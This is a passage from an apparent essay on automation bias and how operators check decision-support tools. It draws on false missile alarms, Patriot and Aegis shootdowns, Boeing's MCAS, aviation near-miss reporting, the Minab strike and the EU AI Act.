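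The direct contact worked because the test data had affected the displays but not the sensors. The officers knew the two were separate, but they evidently did not expect a test to appear on the screens as a real attack. State Department adviser Marshall Shulman wrote in a now-declassified memo that such false alerts were not rare and that complacency about them disturbed him.

Early on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines as a precaution. The Pentagon's screens then showed different figures, while satellites and radars still detected nothing. Within minutes, the officers concluded that the alarm was false.

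The cause was a failed chip, reportedly worth 46 cents, in equipment that sent messages from NORAD to the other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip turned some zeros into twos. The messages lacked an adequate check for this kind of corruption. The officers did not know about the chip, but after November they knew that the screens could show an attack no sensor had detected. The inconsistent numbers also suggested a false alarm. Three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the fault, the false alarm returned. Even with a recent fault known, it was not safe to ignore the screens, and bomber crews again started their engines.

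A second report can wrongly seem to confirm the first. In his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996), Robert Gates, a former CIA director, says that a military aide woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 220 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and the aide called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone Carter, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The second call was more alarming, but it presumably relied on the same faulty displays as the first and so added no evidence. Gates's account is second-hand, and historians are unsure which of the false alarms from this period it describes.

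Stanislav Petrov had less evidence to consult on 26 September 1983. Accounts of that night depend largely on interviews he gave years later, because no full Soviet record is public. Shortly after midnight, the computer that processed satellite data reported one American missile and then four more. Ground radars could have provided independent evidence, but only several minutes later, when any missiles would have risen above the horizon. Petrov said that other operators told him they had registered no missiles, but that his instructions were to rely on the computer.

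He decided within about five minutes, before the radars could confirm or rule out an attack, and told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that the United States would not start a war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellite system. He did not know the cause of the false alarm, which was later traced to sunlight reflecting off high clouds. He later put the odds that he was right at about 50–50, and he found out only when the radars showed nothing and no missiles arrived.

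In the American cases, officers rejected the alarms because independent sensors contradicted them. Petrov had to rely much more on his own judgement, and another competent officer might have reported an attack. The three false alarms are also limited evidence that these procedures work. Officers who rejected every warning would have been right all three times, and there has been no real attack to show whether officers would have recognised one.

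### Reflection machines and defeaters

In 1979 and 1980, people had to seek out the evidence that contradicted the screens. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, propose tools that would prompt operators to look for such evidence or show it to them. They distinguish *weak* automation bias, in which an operator follows a tool without consulting evidence against it, from *strong* automation bias, in which an operator has seen the evidence and follows the tool anyway. They cite a 1992 flight-simulator experiment in which an automated checklist wrongly told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Of the pilots who used it, 75% shut the engine down, compared with 25% of those who used a traditional checklist.

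The first proposal is a *reflection machine*, which asks the operator questions about the tool's output. It might ask an analyst why the tool identified a pump as a centrifuge part, what else the item could be, and which facts about the ship the tool ignored. The analyst has to respond before acting.

The second is a *defeater*, a signal that gives the operator a reason to doubt the output. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt the basis for the output, such as a notice that the tool has not processed every page of the manifest. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as an invoice that describes the same goods as water pumps. For the Patriot crew in Iraq, an undercutting defeater could have been a message next to the missile warning that the system for telling friend from foe was not working. A rebutting one could have been information that a British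 jet was due in the area, if the battery had been able to receive it.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that reflection machines pose less risk of automation bias than other tools because they ask questions instead of stating facts. This is only partly convincing, because questions also direct attention. An analyst who has to answer three questions about the translation of a manifest may never consider whether the manifest belongs to the right ship. Defeaters that use the same model or data as the tool may also miss its errors, and operators may take the lack of an objection as a sign that the output is sound.

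The article is philosophical and reports no experiment. It cites research suggesting that reflection can strengthen critical thinking, but gives no figures for how often a reflection machine or a defeater stops people from acting on a rare wrong output. The closest evidence comes from the experiments on forcing, which had mixed results. A useful test would give operators a tool that is nearly always right and measure both how many of its errors they catch and how much good advice they reject.

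Jovchevski and colleagues accept that reflection needs time, that staff may start answering the questions mechanically, and that too many defeaters would overload them. They suggest varying the questions and adapting them to what the operator says. They also cite an experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which people made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or accuracy. But stressing responsibility had no significant effect in the study of people choosing job candidates, so the effect of accountability may depend on the task or on what people are accountable for.

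### What if there is no time to check?

The obvious objection to all these procedures is that delay can be fatal. A crew facing an incoming missile cannot appoint a critic, and a mayor below a failing dam should not wait for a second engineer. But the procedures take very different amounts of time, and people can do much of the work before any alarm sounds:

| Time available | Procedures that may fit | What to agree beforehand |
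|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A second sensor of a different kind; an automatic defeater | Which sensors must agree, and what to do if one is not working |
| Minutes | Own judgement before the output; a call to the original source; opening a linked document | Whom to call, and which precautions can begin meanwhile |
| Hours | A second reader; an assigned critic; a specialist's review of the original data | Who does the work, what they receive, and when they must finish |

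Labels belong in none of these rows because the writer adds them before the report reaches the person who decides.

In American missile warning, where decisions must be made very quickly, officers follow the principle of *dual phenomenology*, which means looking for confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work in different ways. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars later detect the missile itself. Sunlight on clouds could mislead a satellite but would not produce the same false track on a radar. The rule requires no discussion, though the second sensor may take several minutes to detect anything. But both sensors can pass their data through the same faulty equipment, so officers may still need a direct line to each site.

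People can also take reversible steps during a check. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines while other officers consulted the sensors. This would have saved a few minutes if the reported attack had been real. It was not, so the crews switched the engines off. A commander could likewise have a suspicious ship followed while a specialist reads its manifest. If the suspicion is right, the ship is then much less likely to escape during the check, which makes waiting less risky.

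Precautions taken before an output is verified carry their own risks. An opponent who sees bombers preparing for take-off may suspect an attack and prepare one in return, and a ship's crew may react badly to an aircraft overhead. Those who write the procedure should therefore decide which precautions an unverified output can justify and which must wait for verification.

They also need to decide what happens if the check isn't finished in time. For the dam, the sensible default is to evacuate, because a needless evacuation does much less harm than a flood. For the ship, it may be to keep following without boarding. The choice is much harder for a missile-defence crew, since either default could kill someone. The Patriot crew could have had a rule to hold fire against a lone target whenever their communications and their friend-or-foe system were both out of action. That rule might have saved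 the British pilots, but the crew could have died if the target had been a missile. Officers can at least weigh that choice more carefully before a deployment than in the few seconds after a warning.

Sometimes a decision is urgent only if the output is correct. The boarding party had to hurry only if the Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and the only known evidence for that was the chatbot's claim. Before skipping a check, a commander can ask what would happen if the claim were true and the check took another hour. Radar can show the ship's position, speed and distance from port, which would give a good idea of how long it could be followed before it was out of reach.

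## How does knowledge of a tool's failures reach the person who decides?

Whoever writes a procedure for a commander has to know how the tool can fail. Much of that knowledge comes from people the commander will never meet. The developer knows what data went into the tool and which faults still need fixing. Testers know where it failed in trials. The buyer knows what the contract guarantees, and the trainer decides what to teach operators in the time available.

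Knowledge of a tool's failures can be lost at each hand-over even if nobody hides anything. The hypothetical tool that reads cargo manifests made 40 errors on 1,000 of them, including 12 on the 50 handwritten ones. Suppose the testers report both figures, and the buyer shortens the report to "96% accurate". The trainer then tells operators that the tool is very accurate but they should check anything important. All of this is true, but an analyst with a handwritten manifest never learns that the tool misreads about a quarter of them. If a warning has an 80% chance of being passed on at each of the four hand-overs from developer to tester, buyer, trainer and operator, it has about a 41% chance (0.8^4) of reaching the operator.

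Operators also have to tell developers how they really use a tool, because only operators know this. If they leave it running for days but the developer expects them to switch it off every few hours, neither may realise there is a problem.

### "Very long run times"

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot air-defence battery did not fire at the missile because the battery's computer was searching the wrong part of the sky. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), explains how this happened.

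When a Patriot's radar detects a possible missile, the computer predicts where it will be next. The system then looks only in that area, called the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The computer counted time in tenths of a second from when the crew switched it on, and had only 24 bits in which to convert the count for its calculations. This made the time slightly wrong, and the error grew steadily:

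| Hours without a restart | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The designers had built the Patriot missile defense system to defend Europe against aircraft and to run for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia it ran for days in one place and faced much faster targets. After about 20 hours of continuous running, an incoming missile would be outside the range gate, the area where the radar looked for its target.

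On 11 February, the Army's Patriot Project Office received Israeli data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. Because the shift was proportional to time, anyone with both figures could calculate that tracking would fail after 20 hours (8 × 50 ÷ 20). According to GAO, Army officials did not use the data to make this calculation. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours or more.

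The officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a correction was on its way. They did not define "very long", because they presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike.

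The battery had then been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew had probably last restarted it around the day of the message or earlier. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds and set the clock back to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the battery out of action at most 0.3% of the time. Six batteries protected Dhahran's airfields and ports, so they might have taken turns restarting. A restarted battery would have had a chance to fire at the Scud, though nobody can know whether it would have hit it.

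Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, blames the distance between the people who wrote the Patriot's software and the crews who used it. The US military typically acquires software through the waterfall model, a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment. Operators comment mainly near the end, when changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that 70% to 90% of safety-related decisions are made at the concept stage. If the developers had worked with crews from the beginning, they might have learned how long a Patriot battery could stay switched on.

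Comments that come late can also have no effect. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist with the US Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. Hawley recalled that the Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money.

GAO's chronology suggests that the Army could have prevented the Dhahran failure by improving its own culture and structure, although Ding argues that it could not. The Project Office had the data two weeks before the strike and had already written to users, so it could have told them how many hours the system could run before it needed a restart. Earlier contact with crews would have helped most in finding the fault. Once the office had measured the fault, a clear instruction to restart would probably have done more good than reforming how the Army buys software.

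The Army was also lucky to get the evidence. American commanders had portable data recorders for their Patriots but did not use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders used theirs and shared the results.

### A function missing from the manual

The users at Dhahran received a vague warning, but the pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX received none about MCAS, a function that could push the aircraft's nose down without their command. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings from this sensor set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. MCAS acted on its own instead of advising anyone, so it was not a decision-support tool, but the pilots still needed to know it existed to recognise its failure within seconds.

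According to a 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 2016 to let the company leave MCAS out of the flight manual and pilot training, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about how MCAS worked. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

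Boeing had an argument for leaving MCAS out of the manual. Pilots already had a procedure for a runaway stabiliser, a fault in which the tail surface that tilts the aircraft up or down keeps moving by itself. If they would use the same procedure for an MCAS failure, they did not need to know the cause, and extra pages make a manual harder to use. Boeing also had a financial reason, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX.

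The argument depended on pilots recognising the fault. The House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and considered the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had simulated the nose-down movement without the other alarms that a failed sensor would cause. MCAS also paused when pilots corrected it and started again seconds later, so the fault did not look like a stabiliser moving continuously.

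The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault on another flight. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, and the crew eventually cut the electric power to the stabiliser and landed safely. Boeing was therefore right that pilots could stop MCAS without knowing about it, but on this flight it took three of them. What they had learned did not reach the next crew. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that the log they left for that crew and the mechanics did not mention the continuous stall warning or the procedure they had used. The aircraft crashed the following morning, killing 189 people.

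On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin warning that a false sensor reading could push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure but did not name MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the aircraft, although the FAA estimated after the Lion Air crash that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move it back by hand. They knew the right step but seem to have needed more warning of when it would become too hard to complete. American investigators thought the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's own performance, including their control of the speed.

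### What should a notice to operators contain?

Boeing's worry about overloading pilots was reasonable in general, because operators won't read a notice that lists every known fault. A fact belongs in the notice if it would change what the operator does. By that test, the notice should include "restart every eight hours" and omit the 24-bit calculation, which should still be available to anyone who wants to check the advice.

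A useful notice covers the conditions in which someone tested the tool, its known failure patterns, the dates of its data, its version, and what to do when in doubt. The table gives examples for the Patriot and for the hypothetical manifest reader:

| | Patriot, February 1991 | Manifest reader |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Built to run for a few hours at a time against aircraft | Tested on 1,000 manifests, 50 of them handwritten |
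| Failure pattern | Cannot track a Scud after about 20 hours without a restart | Misreads about 1 in 4 handwritten manifests and 1 in 34 others |
| Data dates | Based on Israeli data received on 11 February | Port records last updated on 1 March |
| Version | All software without the correction of 16 February | Version 3 only |
| When in doubt | Restart, and tell the neighbouring battery first | Open the original, and call the cargo specialist if it is unclear |

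The notice should name the tool's version and expire when the tool changes, because an update can leave operators with an outdated idea of where the tool fails. If a tool draws on many records, one general date for its data is not enough, and each answer should show the age of the records behind it.

Published information about a general language model includes little about how it might fail in a specific decision. Suppose an analyst wants to use GPT-6.2 Astra to decide whether a manifest lists nuclear components. OpenAI's published figure for the model's consistency on financial and business questions is a reason to ask the model more than once, but it does not give the chance of an error on a manifest or show for which manifests the analyst should doubt the answer.

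Developers also publish *system cards*, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 covers an older model but shows how much the error rate depends on the conditions. The model's reasoning version made at least one major factual error in 4.8% of its answers when it had web access and the questions were like those people ask ChatGPT. On a test of short factual questions without web access, it answered 40% wrongly. An analyst on a closed military network should hesitate to rely on the 4.8% figure. The 40% figure may be too high for a question about a manifest, because the answer is in a document the model can read.

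The developer cannot supply all the missing information because it does not know which manifests a command receives, how well they scan, or which specialist is on duty. Developers often publish the date when a model's training data ends, but that date has no bearing on the age of a cargo record that an analyst gives the model. The buyer therefore has to test the model on its own documents and write much of the notice itself.

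### Learning from near misses

Even a well-written notice covers only the failures that have already been found. Operators find others, and aviation has the best-known system for collecting what they find. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

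The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could punish them. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over collecting the reports in what became the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send it accounts of errors and close calls. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, warn the organisations that can fix a hazard, and publish many of the accounts. The system has received more than two million reports.

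The FAA also may not use a report to penalise the person who filed it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of the violation another way. Deliberate violations are not covered. A similar rule for AI tools could protect an analyst who passed on a chatbot's false claim in haste and then reported it, but not one who knowingly invented a source.

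Pooling reports would help most with rare errors. In an earlier example, an operator needed about 500 uses to have a 96% chance of seeing at least two errors with handwritten documents. One operator might take two years to reach 500 uses, but 100 operators would reach it after five uses each. They can see the pattern only if they notice the errors, report them to the same place, and include the tool's version, the question, the original document and how they discovered the mistake.

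The chatbot's false claim about the Chinese ship would have made a valuable report of this kind. A military reporting system would have to keep secret details from outsiders, but cleared staff could remove the ship's name and send other commands a short warning about the failure.

Reports cannot show how often a tool fails, because people choose what to report and nobody counts the uses without an error. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, a pilot told NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System that the 737 MAX flight manual was "inadequate and almost criminally insufficient", four months before another 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia.

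Investigators also need evidence that does not depend on anyone's memory or willingness to talk. An AI tool's log should show who asked for what, which version answered, which records it used and what a person changed afterwards. Without such a log, people may be unable to agree even on whether AI was involved.

### Minab

An American strike hit a school in Minab on 28 February 2026. It has not been established that Maven, Palantir's targeting system, nominated the school as a target. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had been used to identify the school. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported later that month that the lawmakers were still waiting for an official explanation.

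The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation. They said the site went into Maven still classified as a military facility and later "emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. This leaves open whether the software or a person recommended it. Maven also uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets, according to Military Times, so Maven might have affected the school's priority even if it didn't propose the school as a target.

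OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, attributes civilian casualties, including those at the school, to attacks that used the system's recommendations. Anyone who counted AI failures from such entries would include one that nobody has demonstrated.

The evidence for outdated data is much stronger. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military base. The Los Angeles Times reports that an analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. American intelligence therefore had this information for more than six years, but it did not reach the people who chose the target.

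Accounts differ on what warning those people had. According to the Los Angeles Times, some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it is not clear why. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract. If so, the buyer knew about a limit of the tool that some of its operators were unaware of.

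*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an account from CNN's sources that alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform showed that records needed rechecking, and that commanders went ahead despite them to move quickly. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that the outdated intelligence was in two targeting databases. Both accounts could be true if the databases carried alerts and some staff expected Maven to make a further check.

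The alerts may have been easy to dismiss because they were common. According to Aydogan, much of the intelligence behind the first targets was more than ten years old, and analysts had updated mobile and more threatening sites first. An alert that a record is old gives a reason to doubt the record (an undercutting defeater), whereas the analyst's 2019 note was closer to evidence that the record was wrong (a rebutting defeater), since it described changes at this site. Hurried commanders would probably have found the note much harder to dismiss than the alerts.

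After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that reviews underlying intelligence. It has already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times. 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a third-hand account of a Bloomberg report, reports that the military also made dozens of adjustments to Maven and brought in new public data about where civilians are. Some officials and experts still consider the chance of a similar strike high.

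Using public data could be a real improvement, because the school had a website and was active on social media, and these sources are much more independent than a second review of the same outdated record. But the new function could also lead to omission errors, because staff who wrongly expected Maven to flag old data before the strike may now take a missing flag as proof that a target is sound. Staff need to know which sources the function covers and how many known errors it missed in testing, and no such figures are public.

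Changing the software also does not replace the people who might have asked about the school. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 programme that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team for this work shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the school. According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school.

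Few of the lessons have been made public. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials intended to withhold the investigation's report until after the elections at the earliest. Other officials said it had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the lack of any rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. Other commands may have received secret briefings, but allies, researchers and other buyers of similar tools have had to learn from leaks.

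### What European law requires

The EU AI Act of 2024 legally requires some of this information sharing. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in hiring, policing, border control and medicine.

Article 13 requires the provider, usually the developer, to supply clear instructions. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable conditions that could reduce that accuracy, the human oversight it needs, and its maintenance and updates. These instructions are close to the notice described above, but the article does not specifically require each answer to show the age of its data.

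Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is not always enough, since the physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training in judging AI output and still did worse when the AI's advice was wrong. A stricter rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

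Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep any system logs it controls for at least six months and report serious incidents. But the Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to harm such as a death or serious damage to property. A false report that someone catches just in time would normally not count, so the Act does not create anything like aviation's system for reporting near misses.

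Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. So a European commander who buys a targeting tool will have to get proper instructions through the contract, while a European hospital that buys a high-risk diagnostic tool will be legally entitled to them from 2028.

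## What must an organisation do before it relies on such a tool?

A developer's good instructions achieve little if the organisation teaches its staff to trust the tool without question. The US Army and Navy show how much such teaching can differ. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, which protects warships, both scan the sky, track what they find and guide missiles to a target. Crews can set either system to recommend a target and wait for approval, or to fire unless somebody stops it. In the second setting, the system is no longer a decision-support tool, because a crew that does nothing has in effect agreed to fire.

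Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from Georgetown University, argue that the Army taught its crews to lean towards the machine and the Navy taught its crews to lean towards people:

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Fire automatically, under guidance from 2002 | People decide, with automatic functions as an option |
| Crew's part in identification | Small when the system identifies targets automatically | Several qualified sailors work on each contact, even with automatic functions on |
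| Training | Rote drills | A 1991 manual called training "never-ending" and warned that equipment fails |
| Stopping an automatic shot | A person can halt it | A person can halt it |
| Expected attitude | Trust the system and react fast | Doubt the system and check |

The table does not isolate the effect of organisation, because the equipment differs too. An Aegis crew can switch on automatic identification, filtering and firing separately. John Hawley, the Army psychologist who tested the early Patriot interface, describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can step in.

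According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted that mode from Safeguard, a system that the US deployed briefly in the 1970s to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, a mistaken shot would have been a small worry. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly and mistakes are easier to make. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

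The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's mind. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was very pleased with the results. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but nobody had died in one. Over the following years the Army shortened training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble. After the 2003 war, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This is Hawley's own account, and he admits that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error people will make but not when or how often.

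### Two aircraft in 2003

In the first error, described earlier, a Patriot crew mistook a British Tornado for a missile that homes in on radars. The rules allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. A British inquiry, published in 2004, found that they had about a minute to decide and had been trained on generic threats but not on how to spot a false alarm. It also found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet if they had waited, because its flight path was changing.

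Two days later an American F-16 pilot took a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired at its radar. Nobody died.

Commanders had meanwhile added a safeguard meant to give people a second look at each target. They left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone returned it to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know about the setting or forgot it under pressure.

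With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor searched for a target with its own seeker, found a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the shot after launch. Hawley considers this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and may not have known they had fired at an aircraft.

With the safeguard in place, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. A rehearsal with a crew and the system in automatic mode might have revealed this, but the safeguard went into use during a war, within about ten days of the first accident.

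The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then barred crews from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. Within two weeks, the command had gone from trusting Patriot too much to making it largely unusable in practice, and it was luck that no more missiles came.

By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. That 18% error rate matters to a crew about to fire, not the excellent-sounding rate of about one friendly aircraft shot down per 20,000 sorties, which comes from dividing the same two errors into the 41,000 sorties mentioned earlier.

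### An Aegis crew and an airliner

Giving people the last word may not prevent errors like the Patriot shootdowns, even if trust in the machine caused those. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before.

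The crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them, but Aegis had correct information that it was civilian and climbing. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita use the case to show that people who have learned to be sceptical of a system can still misread it or fail to trust it when they should.

It is less certain that the crew distrusted Aegis, because they may never have taken in what it showed. After the Navy's investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking at ways to show on the ship's large displays whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. If the sailors missed a number on a smaller screen, a better display might have helped them, but more trust in Aegis would not have.

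The Navy's 1991 manual also shows that scepticism need not make people cautious. It warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might be faulty, so a missing reply proved little, and it advised getting other aircraft to look at the contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, sailors had to assume that the contact was an enemy, so they could doubt the equipment and still fire. The manual appeared three years after the shootdown, so it may not describe what the Vincennes crew had learned.

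A larger crew does not guarantee more independent checks either. If one sailor wrongly reports over a shared voice circuit that an aircraft is descending, everyone on the circuit hears the same mistake.

Two shootdowns by Patriot and one by Aegis are too few to show which service's approach is safer. Giving people the final decision helps only if they can see the relevant evidence and judge it better than the system does, under the pressure they will actually face. An organisation can test whether they can do this.

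### Testing the operator and the tool together

An organisation that buys a tool will usually see a score for the tool, and it may know how well its staff perform without it. It cannot work out from these two figures how well the staff will perform with the tool. In *joint testing*, testers measure how well operators perform while using the tool, separately for cases in which the tool performs well, moderately and badly.

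In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses in this way. Each person reviewed ten past cases from intensive care and rated their worry about each patient on a scale up to 10. Better performance meant concentrating that worry on the patients who really were heading for an emergency.

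Everyone saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. In some cases they had no AI help. In others they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI notes marking the relevant data, or both.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. The measure cannot be the share of right answers, because that cannot fall by more than 100%. A drop that large may mean that participants ended up more worried about the stable patients than about those in danger, which would fit the researchers' remark that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

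Nurses working alone easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm was weak. When they saw its predictions, they did not reliably recognise which were wrong, and they lost their advantage on those cases. The algorithm was strong on other cases, so in principle the nurses and the algorithm could have made up for each other's weaknesses.

Adding the notes to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the marked data did not support the prediction. Rayo explains in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

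Nearly all the participants were students, and 12 nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would do. A nurse on a ward can also look at the patient. Morey and colleagues say neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from a tool's mistakes, but the mammography experiment described earlier did find a benefit from experience. Either way, a hospital would do better to test its own nurses than to assume the senior ones will recover from the tool's mistakes.

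An organisation also has to avoid averaging the results. Suppose it tests a tool for reading cargo manifests with its own analysts, and then scales the results to the mix of cases it expects:

| Tool's performance | Cases | Errors by analysts alone | Errors by analysts with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 135 | 27 |
| Mediocre | 80 | 16 | 16 |
| Poor | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| All | 1,000 | 155 | 57 |

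The tool cuts total errors by almost two thirds, but errors rise from 4 to 14 in the cases where it performs badly, which the bottom row alone doesn't show. If each error in those cases does more than about 11 times as much harm as an error elsewhere, the analysts do less harm without the tool. The organisation could then keep the tool for routine cargo and have an analyst read the original whenever the answer might lead to a boarding.

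Testers have to choose cases where the tool fails, because a tool that rarely errs would otherwise produce too few failures to measure. But operators who see frequent errors become suspicious, so such a test probably shows them at their most alert.

Airport security works around this problem with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The screener learns afterwards that the weapon was not there. A command could plant false reports among real ones at a realistic rate, as long as someone was ready to stop them before anybody acted on them.

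Joint tests are slower and more expensive than automatic tests of a tool alone, as Morey and colleagues acknowledge, and few organisations seem to run them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review of AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, found 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two evaluated nurses and AI working together in live care, and the review found no study of how people were held to account or how things were put right after an AI error.

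### Rules to set before the tool arrives

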